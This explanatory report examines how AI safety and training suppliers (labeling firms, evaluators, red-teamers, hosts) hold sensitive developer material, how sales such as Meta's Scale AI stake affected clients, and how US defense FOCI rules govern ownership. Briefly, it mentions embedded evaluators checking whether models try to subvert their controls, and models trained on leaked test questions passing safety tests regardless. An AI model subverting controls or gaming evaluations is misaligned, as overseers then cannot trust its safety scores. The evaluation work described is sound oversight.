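# Ownership-change safeguards for contractors that hold sensitive AI safety and training data

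## What outside suppliers hold for AI developers, and why their owners matter

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, buy some of their training and testing work from outside companies and nonprofits. These AI suppliers write and grade training examples, try to make a model misbehave before its release, or run the computers and software that training needs. Most of them need confidential material to do this work, and investors or rivals can buy them. Ownership-change safeguards are the laws, contract terms and technical measures that protect the material when a supplier is bought. The most developed set comes from US defense contracting, where the government limits foreign owners' influence over companies that hold official secrets. Whether similar safeguards suit AI suppliers depends first on what each supplier holds, which varies widely.

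### The suppliers and what they receive

A data-labeling firm recruits people to produce training data by writing sample answers, or by comparing two answers from a model and marking the better one. The developer then trains the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a disclosure questionnaire from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists such human annotation among the usual ways to acquire data, along with web crawling and licensing. For a typical job, the firm receives prompts, outputs from a model still in training, instructions for the workers, and a grading rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each element earns.

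Evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Red-teamers attack it to find ways past its safeguards, and many organizations do both. Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, draws on more than 15,000 testers. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it promises clients reproducible transcripts, severity judgments and raw data from the attempts, along with scores that compare a model with its own earlier versions and with other companies' models. Evaluators also hold test questions that they keep secret so that no model can be trained on them.

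Outside testing often starts well before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

In a post about two security incidents, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) gives an unusually clear account of what such a supplier holds. It sorts the data it gets from AI companies into four classes, two of them sensitive. One sensitive class covers outputs from private models and the keys to non-public models or models without their production safeguards. The other covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR holds secrets from several competing developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their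 most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Experiment-tracking firms sell software that records training runs, including the settings, the error at each step and the test scores. These records serve as the developer's lab notebook and often sit on the tracking firm's servers. Hosting firms rent out the machines on which models train or answer users. A model's builder and its host can be different organizations. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* illustrates this with a customer-service chatbot.

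Of these suppliers, only the host routinely holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a machine has to load them to run the model. A tracking firm holds weights if its client also stores checkpoints there. Labeling firms don't need them, and evaluators mostly don't get them, since they send questions over a network connection and save the answers. METR's list of what it handles includes keys and transcripts but not weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings are an exception because they have to read the numbers inside it as it runs, though they can do that on the developer's machines. A host can also hold weights without being able to read them. Irregular, an AI security company, describes confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that nothing outside can see into.

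### What a new owner would get

Nobody appears to have measured how fast this material ages, so the last column below is a judgment.

| Material | What a new owner could do with it | Can the developer take it back? | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and grading rubrics | Train a rival model; infer what the developer is trying to improve | Only by trusting a promise to delete | Over months or years |
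| Red-team results | Repeat the attacks on the released model | No, but the developer can fix the weakness | Quickly for one attack after a fix; slowly for a method that works on many models |
| Held-out test questions | Train a model to pass the test | No; someone has to write new questions | As a test, at the moment of the leak |
| Access to an unreleased model | Learn its abilities early; train a cheaper model on its answers | Yes, by cancelling the key, though saved answers remain | Mostly by the release date, except for versions without safeguards |
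| Model weights | Run the model without limits, strip out its safeguards, build on it | No | When freely available models catch up; for dangerous abilities, possibly never |

Of the things a supplier holds, access is the only one a developer can really withdraw, and the developer must first notice that something is wrong. In March 2026 an attacker stole one of METR's keys and used it for three weeks before anyone noticed, running up usage worth about $600,000. The key gave access only to public models. METR was used to heavy traffic from its own experiments, and it wasn't paying for the usage, so no bill revealed the theft. Activity by a new owner's staff would look even more ordinary, because they would be using accounts the supplier already has.

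Red-team results are most dangerous before the flaws they describe are fixed. Developers know this. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. If a contractor were sold before the fixes were made, its new owner would get a list of working attacks.

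Training a model on held-out questions harms everyone who relies on the test. The model will score well whether or not it is safe, and the published score won't show that it had already seen the questions.

### What counts as a change of control

A change of control is a transaction that lets a different person direct a company. The clearest example is buying most of the voting shares. The buyer elects the board, the board appoints the managers, and the managers decide who may open which files.

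A smaller stake can have much the same effect if it comes with rights. An investor with 20 percent of the shares, a board seat and a veto over the budget reads the board papers and learns who the clients are and what they are testing. The investor can also make it hard for the managers to refuse a request, even though it can't order an engineer to hand over a client's transcripts.

Hiring a supplier's founder is harder to classify. No one has to buy shares, so a contract that defines change of control by a percentage of shares won't cover it. But the founder takes detailed knowledge of clients' projects to the new job. If the founder keeps voting shares while working for a client's rival, the rival also gains considerable influence over how those shares are voted. A company can also buy a stake and hire the founder together, as Meta did with the labeling firm Scale AI in 2025.

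Nonprofits such as METR have no shares to sell, but control over them can still change through new board members or a merger. A funder they can't operate without may also come to direct them in practice.

### Three kinds of harm

A foreign state can reach a supplier's material through an owner that it controls or can compel. US defense rules call this condition foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Model weights and records of safeguard failures matter most because a state can use both without selling a product, and the threat of a breach-of-contract lawsuit is unlikely to deter it. Outsiders already target evaluators. In May 2026, hackers who seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models mounted a sustained attack on METR. METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data, but an owner could get such data from a supplier without hacking.

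Access by a competitor is a separate problem, and the competitor may well be a domestic company, which rules on foreign investment don't cover. The best evidence that evaluators hold information a competitor would want comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked why, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that the material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers", and declined to supply it. Whoever directs METR therefore directs staff who know things that Anthropic won't show to Parliament.

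Developers are also plausible buyers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. This account is second-hand and may be wrong in its details. Such a purchase would have given OpenAI control of anything Goodfire held for other developers and ended Goodfire's standing as an outside judge of OpenAI's models, though it would not have exposed any of OpenAI's own secrets.

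An evaluator can lose its independence without any data leaking. An owner who wants more favorable findings can get them through budgets and appointments, without reading any transcripts. An information barrier, meaning rules and systems that stop one part of a corporate group from seeing what another part holds, may therefore protect a client's data from a competitor but do nothing to keep the evaluation honest, which requires a different remedy.

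Some critics think evaluators' independence is already weak, even without a change of owner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't check Anthropic because METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR itself discloses the ties. The point about revocable access seems stronger, and it also limits what ownership rules can achieve. They can keep a buyer from pressuring an evaluator, but a developer that controls the evaluator's access can still do so.

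### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators typically worked from their own offices with an API key and some documents. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access on a par with employees'.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model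 architectures, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), which draws on the announcement. These terms restrict redactions more tightly than those for the heavily redacted study of research speed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Accenture, a publicly traded consulting company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, 2026, and named four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the job, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible. METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire will analyze the internals of models, mainly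 to help OpenAI's own researchers, which led Mowshowitz to remark that this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

Outside assessors get less access than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that assessors can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

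Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest set of terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. It can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models, but the complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

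Embedding staff at the developer changes what a buyer of the evaluator would acquire. When the work happens on the developer's premises and devices, fewer files need to reach the supplier's servers, and the developer can end access by collecting the laptops. This is an improvement over the older arrangement. METR found in May 2026 that some sensitive model outputs had accidentally entered a database that outsiders could in principle have queried. But embedded staff also learn far more than remote testers did, and the developer cannot take back what they remember. A buyer who wanted that knowledge would have to retain those staff or hire them away.

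The published terms on conflicts of interest mostly cover individuals, or what the evaluator itself owns. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually means a wait before someone may take a conflicting job. METR (2026) has described its internal confidentiality rules, which include six levels of secrecy, animal codenames for unreleased models, and a restriction that only the researchers on an evaluation may see that model's output. These rules are sensible protection against gossip and intruders, but new management could rewrite them.

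None of this covers the sale of the evaluator. Transluce's list of terms has no clause on a change of control, METR's account of its confidentiality rules doesn't mention one, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published any right to advance notice, to object, or to have material returned. The closest public rule on ownership is in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

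## What happened when AI suppliers changed owners

No sale of an embedded evaluator has become public, so evidence on how a sale affects clients must come from other suppliers. Since 2019, buyers have bought all or part of several labeling firms and makers of testing software. The largest deal by far came in 2025, when Scale AI was selling training data to most of the big AI developers and one of them, Meta, bought almost half of the company.

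### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale began in 2016 by hiring large numbers of contractors to label images and text. By 2025 it also used historians, scientists and other people with advanced degrees, whose annotations could cost clients $100 each, according to Verdict, a business news site relaying Reuters' reporting. Scale took in $870 million in 2024, of which Google paid $150 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were also clients. Expensive orders suggest where a client's models are weak, since a developer is unlikely to pay $100 for an expert's answer on a subject its model already handles well.

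On June 12, 2025, Meta announced that it was paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes the stake as a non-voting minority. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board (Fortune, 2025). He took roughly ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Meta got no board seats beyond the one Wang already held (Tech Edition, 2025). A change-of-control clause set at half the shares or votes would therefore not have applied.

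It is less clear who now holds the voting power at Scale. A Scale spokesperson told CNBC (2025) that Meta had none. But Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* cites a person familiar with the terms, who said that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang and that he had not previously had voting control. Both accounts could be true, but the second rests on a single unnamed source and needs some caution. If it is correct, Wang gained control of Scale by going to work for a competitor of its clients. Wang's two roles are better established. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (December 2026) described him as both chairman of Scale and chief AI officer of Meta.

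The advocacy group Public Knowledge asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that review mergers, to look beyond the form of the deal. Its *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction* (2025) calls the purchase a "de facto vertical merger", meaning that Meta had in effect bought its own supplier, and argues that Meta deliberately kept its stake below 50 percent to avoid scrutiny. Meta's motive is hard to prove from outside, but the price suggests that it wanted more than an ordinary investment. Meta paid more for a non-voting stake of less than half of Scale than investors had thought the whole company was worth a year earlier ($13.8 billion).

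The way Meta paid also affected who bore the risk. Newcomer reports that the money was structured as a dividend, so Scale's investors received cash while keeping some of their stake. They would keep that cash even if every other AI developer stopped buying from Scale. The prospect of losing clients could therefore do little to deter the people who stood to gain from the sale, although it is often expected to stop a supplier from selling to the wrong buyer.

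### What Scale promised its clients

Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer who replaced Wang as interim chief executive, insisted in an open letter in his first days that Scale was still independent, would stay "model-agnostic", and was as committed as before to protecting customer data. He also promised that Scale's researchers would keep publishing unbiased leaderboards, which rank competing models.

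*What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), posted on Scale's blog on June 18, gave more detail. It said Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information, and would have the same protections and restrictions as any other client. Scale would isolate each customer's data and operations. Wang would act like any outside director, with no part in day-to-day management or customers' projects. Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal (stepping out of a discussion or decision) where a director might otherwise see competitively sensitive information. Two weeks later, in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Droege repeated that Meta, a client since 2019, had no preferential access to anything.

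These promises cover the right subjects, but clients had to trust Scale to keep them. Lennon and Levinson name no outsider who decides when Wang must recuse himself, and they offer no way for clients to inspect the separation between clients' data and Meta's. They cite outside security tests and three recognized security standards (SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP). Such reviews cover matters like who can log in to a system and how the company handles an intrusion, but they are a poor test of whether a large shareholder can influence the managers who control access.

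Recusal also did not address what Wang already knew. He had helped build Scale since 2016 and was running it when its clients placed their orders for 2025, so when he began directing a competing model, he would have had a good idea of what Google and OpenAI were buying.

### How Scale's clients responded

Reuters soon reported that Google, Scale's largest client, planned to leave. Google had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over the work, which Verdict says had a 2025 budget of $200 million. Microsoft and xAI were also considering leaving. Google declined to comment, so the report of its plan relies on unnamed sources, but CNBC noted in November that several outlets had since reported that Google and xAI paused their work with Scale.

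OpenAI's public position changed within days. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep buying from Scale, one of its many data vendors. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025), published on June 16, quotes her argument that acquisitions are bound to happen and that companies would slow innovation if they "ice each other out". On June 19, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the company was ending the work.

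OpenAI's spokesperson told Metz that the company had already been winding down its use of Scale before the Meta deal, though the timing makes its departure look like a reaction. The spokesperson said OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that Scale couldn't supply the specialist knowledge it needed for reasoning models and agents, and that Scale provided only a small fraction of its data. Forbes had also reported before the confirmation that the wind-down had been going on for months. Meta's purchase may have hastened OpenAI's departure, but the departure is weak evidence that clients abandon a supplier when a rival buys into it.

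Google's case is stronger evidence. Its budget for Scale had risen from $150 million to $200 million, so it doesn't seem to have been cutting back already. Reuters' sources also gave ownership as a reason, saying AI developers feared that sharing proprietary data with Scale could reveal their plans to a rival.

Scale's competitors quickly marketed themselves as neutral. VnExpress quotes the head of Turing as saying that the company had secured $50 million in potential contracts in two weeks, and the head of Handshake as saying that demand tripled overnight. Both had an interest in exaggerating these figures. Still, because these competitors existed, Scale's clients could move new work elsewhere fairly quickly. A developer that depends on one evaluator with rare expertise would find it much harder to switch.

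### Scale by late 2026

Scale laid off 200 full-time employees in July 2025, about 14 percent of its workforce. In November its chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that the company still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" and that its data business had grown every month since the deal. He wouldn't discuss individual customers. At the time, Scale's website listed Meta as a client but not OpenAI, Google or xAI.

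Scale told Forbes that its revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, calls this the best revenue in the company's history. But Newcomer reported at the time of the deal that people had expected Scale to reach $2 billion that year. Scale could therefore have lost a lot of business it would otherwise have won, even though its revenue grew by about 15 percent.

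Droege also moved investment from data labeling to AI applications for large companies and governments. The US Defense Department signed contracts with Scale worth $99 million in August 2025 and $100 million in September. A year later Scale hired Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as permanent chief executive. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reports that the company expected applications to overtake data within 18 months.

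In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps AI developers refine their most advanced models. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names OpenAI and Google among the developers the team serves, though this doesn't establish that either is a paying client today. Scale attributed the cuts to its customers' changing needs and said it was still investing in the business. Sina Finance lists Scale's clients that month as the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Defense Department, of which only Meta is a large AI developer. The list may be incomplete, but it is consistent with Scale having survived the deal mainly by finding clients that don't compete with Meta.

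### OpenAI and Promptfoo

On March 9, 2026, nine months after confirming that it was leaving Scale, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes software for testing and red-teaming AI applications. A user supplies test inputs, picks one or more models, and sets criteria for a good answer, and the software runs the tests and scores the results. It works with models from OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic and Google, and customers of those competitors relied on it.

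Promptfoo had only 23 employees, but *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by its founders Webster and D'Angelo, reports that more than 350,000 developers used its technology, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies. OpenAI wanted to build that technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Neither company disclosed the price.

The two announcements differ on neutrality. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the software open source, keep serving existing customers, and support "a diverse range of providers and models". In its announcement, OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project but didn't mention competitors' models. OpenAI added in a post on X that Promptfoo would keep its current license and that support for existing customers would continue, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500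 companies*.

Neither announcement made any promise about client data. Scale had told its clients that Meta would not see their files, but Promptfoo's paying customers got no public commitment about who at OpenAI could see test results, records of successful attacks or other material that Promptfoo held for them. Their contracts may well limit this access, but those contracts aren't public.

For users of the free version the gap is smaller, because they can run the software on their own machines without sending their tests and results to Promptfoo. However, according to a commentary by TinyFish, the default grader for red-team tests runs on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Someone who tests a competitor's model with that setting would normally be sending its answers to OpenAI for scoring. This arrangement predates the purchase, but anyone testing an unreleased model has good reason to check which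 grader they are using.

Promptfoo's MIT license gave users their best protection because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. If OpenAI dropped support for other companies' models, users could continue from an earlier version. This protects them better than a pledge because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. TinyFish objects that a copy of the code would not bring along the project's 248 contributors or the companies that have adopted it. That seems right, so OpenAI still has a lot of influence over which models the tool tests well. TinyFish also found no announced "governance firewall" between the open-source project and OpenAI's own products.

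So far OpenAI has kept the promises that outsiders can check. In a notice dated March 16, a week after the announcement, Promptfoo told users that it had joined OpenAI and kept its license. In November, *Promptfoo* (Cankurt, 2026) still listed Anthropic and Google among the supported providers and showed recent releases of the software. In June, OpenAI said that it was closing its own testing product, Evals, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). The tool has stayed open to competitors' models for eight months, which is encouraging, but it is a short test. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has learned anything from the paying customers' results.

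### Purchases that closed a service

Some buyers want a supplier's staff or technology but not its clients. OpenAI bought Rockset, a database company, in June 2024 and gave existing customers until September 30 to move elsewhere. Humanloop, whose software helped companies write and test prompts, told customers in July 2025 that it was shutting down. Its founders and much of its team joined Anthropic in August, and its service ended on September 8. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Neptune.ai, whose experiment-tracking software it used. Neptune said its hosted service would end on March 4, 2026.

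Customers of Rockset and Neptune therefore had about three months to leave, and Humanloop's had less than two. Humanloop and Neptune gave customers ways to export their records and said they would delete whatever remained after the closing date. For a firm that used Neptune, those records could include years of training runs, and it would lose anything it didn't export in time. Acquired suppliers don't always close. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for testing product features, and said Statsig would continue to serve its customers.

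A closure is hard on clients but can protect their secrets better than continued service does. If the supplier really deletes its files, the new owner has none to read, and no one has to rely on recusals or separate folders. But clients usually have only the supplier's word that it has erased the backups too. The supplier also still holds everything during the notice period, when its staff may already be preparing to work for the buyer. Anthropic reduced this second problem in Humanloop's case by hiring the team without buying the company's assets, so it did not acquire Humanloop's client records as part of a purchase, although it did gain the people who had worked with those clients.

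Three months is probably enough to move a set of prompts. It would work badly for an evaluator halfway through testing an unreleased model, because the developer might have to delay the release or go ahead without the results.

### A foreign buyer: Appen and Figure Eight

All the buyers described so far were American, and their clients worried about competition. In March 2019 the Australian labeling company Appen agreed to buy Figure Eight, a San Francisco labeling firm formerly called CrowdFlower. Appen paid $175 million upfront and agreed to pay up to $125 million more depending on results. A month earlier, The Intercept had reported that Google used Figure Eight's online workers to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage. The workers didn't know what the images were for.

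An Australian company thus bought a firm whose workforce had reportedly handled material for a US military program. Neither company appears to have published any special arrangement to protect that material, and no harm from the sale is publicly known. The purchase was less worrying because Australia is a close US ally. The images were presumably unclassified, since ordinary online workers had labeled them. If so, the work probably fell outside US rules on foreign ownership of companies with classified contracts, though a hostile state could still have learned something from the images about what the military was training its systems to recognize.

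### Fear of misuse and evidence of it

| Deal | Kind of buyer | Warning to clients | Protection for their material | What clients did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Scale AI | Rival of the largest clients | None in public beyond press leaks a few days earlier | Scale's own promises on access, data separation and recusal | Google reportedly planned to leave; OpenAI left, having already cut back |
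| OpenAI and Promptfoo | Rival of companies whose models users test | About a week | Open license for the code; no public promise on client data | No large departure reported |
| Anthropic and Humanloop | AI developer hiring the team | Under two months | Export, then deletion | Had to leave |
| OpenAI and Neptune.ai | AI developer and existing client | About three months | Export, then deletion | Had to leave |
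| OpenAI and Rockset | AI developer | About three months | Time to move elsewhere | Had to leave |
| Appen and Figure Eight | Foreign company in the same trade | No special notice known | None made public | No large departure reported |

None of these cases has produced public evidence that a buyer misused a client's material. There is evidence of fear of misuse, and that fear alone was enough to put a contract worth $200 million a year at risk. No source shows that Meta obtained Google's data through Scale, although people sometimes tell the story that way. Scale has consistently denied giving Meta any access.

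The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because misuse of this kind would be very hard to detect. If Meta's training data had improved after Wang arrived, the cause could have been a leaked grading rubric or nine years of experience in the business, and an outsider looking at the finished model couldn't tell which. A client that found misuse might also prefer to settle the matter privately. And the clients with the most to lose reportedly stopped sending new work within weeks, which left less to misuse.

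Leaving a supplier does not protect material that a client has already handed over. No client appears to have said publicly whether it asked Scale to delete its earlier prompts and rubrics, or whether it got proof that Scale had done so. The original contract would have to give the client a right to notice before a sale and to certified deletion afterward. No independent body appears to have been responsible, in any of these deals, for checking that the buyer and the supplier kept their promises.

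## How foreign ownership of a US defense contractor is reported and judged

Scale AI's clients had little more than Scale's assurances about what Meta could see. By contrast, when a foreign company buys a US contractor that holds classified information, a government agency examines the purchase and can end the contractor's access to that information. The review is part of the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from a 1993 executive order and protects classified information that the government shares with companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a part of the Defense Department that older documents call the Defense Security Service (DSS), handles most of the work. In 2023 it also served 35 agencies outside the department,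 according to *FOCI Update*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

### The facility clearance

A company may see classified information only if it has a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company as a whole is eligible, and its employees have personal clearances. The conditions are in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's online text of the main rule, 32 CFR part 117. A company can't apply for its own clearance, so a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company must need the access, be a US organization located in the United States, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must also be cleared.

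The government has power over a contractor's ownership because it can withdraw the contractor's security clearance without suing anyone or proving that a secret leaked. A contractor that loses its clearance must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed, and can no longer do work that requires a clearance. A company that depends on classified contracts could lose most of its revenue, so a buyer whose price is based on that revenue has good reason to settle the security terms before buying.

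This threat works best on a buyer who wants the business. A buyer who wants only the secrets might accept losing the contracts, so the program needs other protections too. For example, each cleared employee signs a nondisclosure agreement with the US government, so a new owner can't free them to reveal what they remember. By contrast, an AI supplier's staff may owe secrecy only to their employer, depending on their contracts.

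### The definition of FOCI

Under 32 CFR 117.11, a US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract. An owner could harm performance without any leak, for instance by moving the best engineers to another project. "Foreign interest" covers foreign governments and their representatives, businesses organized under foreign law, and anyone who is not a US citizen or national.

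A foreign owner's power over a contractor counts as foreign ownership, control, or influence even if the owner has never used it. The government-wide directive, 32 CFR 2004.34, titled *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* in the eCFR, includes a foreign interest that "is not currently exercising the power, but could". The Department of Defense's manual for its own officials, *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), uses the phrase "whether or not exercised". An owner's good behavior can therefore affect how much protection the government demands, but it doesn't take the company outside the definition. This seems right for information, because misuse is hard to prove afterwards.

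The directive refers to a foreign interest holding this unused power, but 117.11 refers to a "foreign government", which, read literally, would leave out private foreign owners. This is probably a drafting error, since much of the rest of 117.11 deals with foreign companies and shareholders, and the definition that the Congressional Research Service quotes from DCSA covers any foreign interest.

### What a contractor must disclose

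Contractors declare their foreign connections on Standard Form 328 (SF 328). A revised version took effect on May 12, 2025 (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, 2025). The form has nine questions (Department of Defense, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, 2025).

| Subject | When the contractor must answer yes |
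|---|---|
| Shareholders | A foreign person holds 5 percent or more of any class of stock, or of the capital |
| Holdings abroad | The contractor owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business |
| Directors and managers | Any of them is a foreign person |
| Power over appointments or decisions | A foreign person has it, used or not |
| Contracts and understandings | There are any with a foreign person |
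| Debts and obligations | There are any to a foreign person |
| Income | 5 percent or more comes from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from all of them together |
| Managers' outside roles | A manager also works for, advises or represents a foreign person |
| Anything else | Other facts suggest that a foreign person could gain access to government information or harm a government contract |

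A US company counts as a foreign person here if a foreigner controls it, so a buyer can't avoid the questions by setting up a Delaware subsidiary. The 2025 revision also tightened the income test. The earlier General Services Administration (GSA) form covered combined foreign income only if it was 30 percent or more. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* page lists a further revision dated February 2026.

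The percentage thresholds determine what a contractor must disclose, and crossing one doesn't mean the company is under FOCI. A contractor that answers yes to a question must submit supporting documents. For questions about shareholders, these include a list of owners with their shares of the equity and votes, a chart of every entity above the company, and any shareholder agreements. For loans, the contractor must describe any stock it has pledged and any term that would let outsiders take over its operations. Nonprofits must break down their foreign membership by country and identify foreigners with special rights.

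Meta's deal with Scale shows that these reporting rules cover more than a clause that applies only when someone buys half the votes. If Meta had been foreign and Scale a cleared contractor, Scale would have had to answer yes to the first question because of Meta's 49 percent stake. The stake would have counted even without voting rights, because the 5 percent threshold applies to any class of stock. Scale would have had to give two more yes answers, one because Alexandr Wang held a position at Meta while he sat on Scale's board and one because Meta had contracts with Scale as a client. The government would also have received the documents that show who controlled the votes.

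The weakness of this process is that it relies on contractors to describe themselves. The form warns that knowingly false statements to the government are a crime, and officials also use securities filings, company bylaws and other records. But a contractor may not know who is behind an investor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), an earlier version of the rule, said that if an investment fund whose backers nobody could identify held 5 percent or more of a company, DSS could refuse the company a clearance.

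### Reporting a sale and proposing a plan

Contractors must report any material change in their answers, but the duty to report a sale begins much earlier. Under section 117.8, a contractor must write to its supervising agency when it enters discussions that "may reasonably lead to effective ownership or control by a foreign interest". Once it is negotiating a merger or takeover, section 117.11 requires it to name the foreign investor, state the kind of transaction, and submit a plan for dealing with the foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), along with copies of the purchase, loan and shareholder agreements.

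A subcontractor that makes such a report must also notify the company that hired it. That company then learns of a possible sale while it can still prepare, which Scale's clients had little chance to do. This early warning depends on contractors reporting promptly, and auditors have found some that reported late.

The plan depends on the source of the foreign influence. If the source is a loan, the contractor might renegotiate or repay it. If the contractor earns too much of its income from one foreign customer, it can look for other customers or move its classified work into a separate unit. Foreign ownership calls for a formal arrangement, which can be as light as a board resolution or as heavy as giving the owner's votes to US citizens whom the government approves.

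The 2014 rule set deadlines for this exchange. When DSS told a company to produce a plan, the company had 30 days to do so. If it missed the deadline, DSS would stop processing its application or move to revoke its clearance. Once it received a plan, DSS had 30 days to respond. A company also had 30 days to appeal the FOCI finding, or the measures DSS wanted, to the agency's director.

DCSA's review often runs alongside one by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies under the Treasury Department that examines foreign purchases of US businesses for security risks. DCSA considers the clearance separately and on a different timetable, but it can recommend a full CFIUS investigation if it can't agree on a plan with the companies or if the contractor fails to report properly.

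### How DCSA weighs the risk

Section 117.11 lists eight factors for DCSA to consider. Three are whether the people involved have a record of spying on US government or commercial targets, transferring technology without permission, or breaking US laws and contracts. DCSA also considers whether a foreign government owns part of the buyer, what security agreements the foreign country has with the United States, how sensitive the information is, and the source and extent of foreign power over the company, up to the ultimate parent. The eighth factor is anything else that shows foreigners could influence the company.

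Officials have to consider these factors together, and the rule assigns them no weights. A majority purchase by a private company from a close ally may well be easier to approve than a small stake held by a hostile state. The decision also depends on what information the contractor holds, so the same buyer could be acceptable for a firm that handles routine secrets but not for one that works on nuclear weapons.

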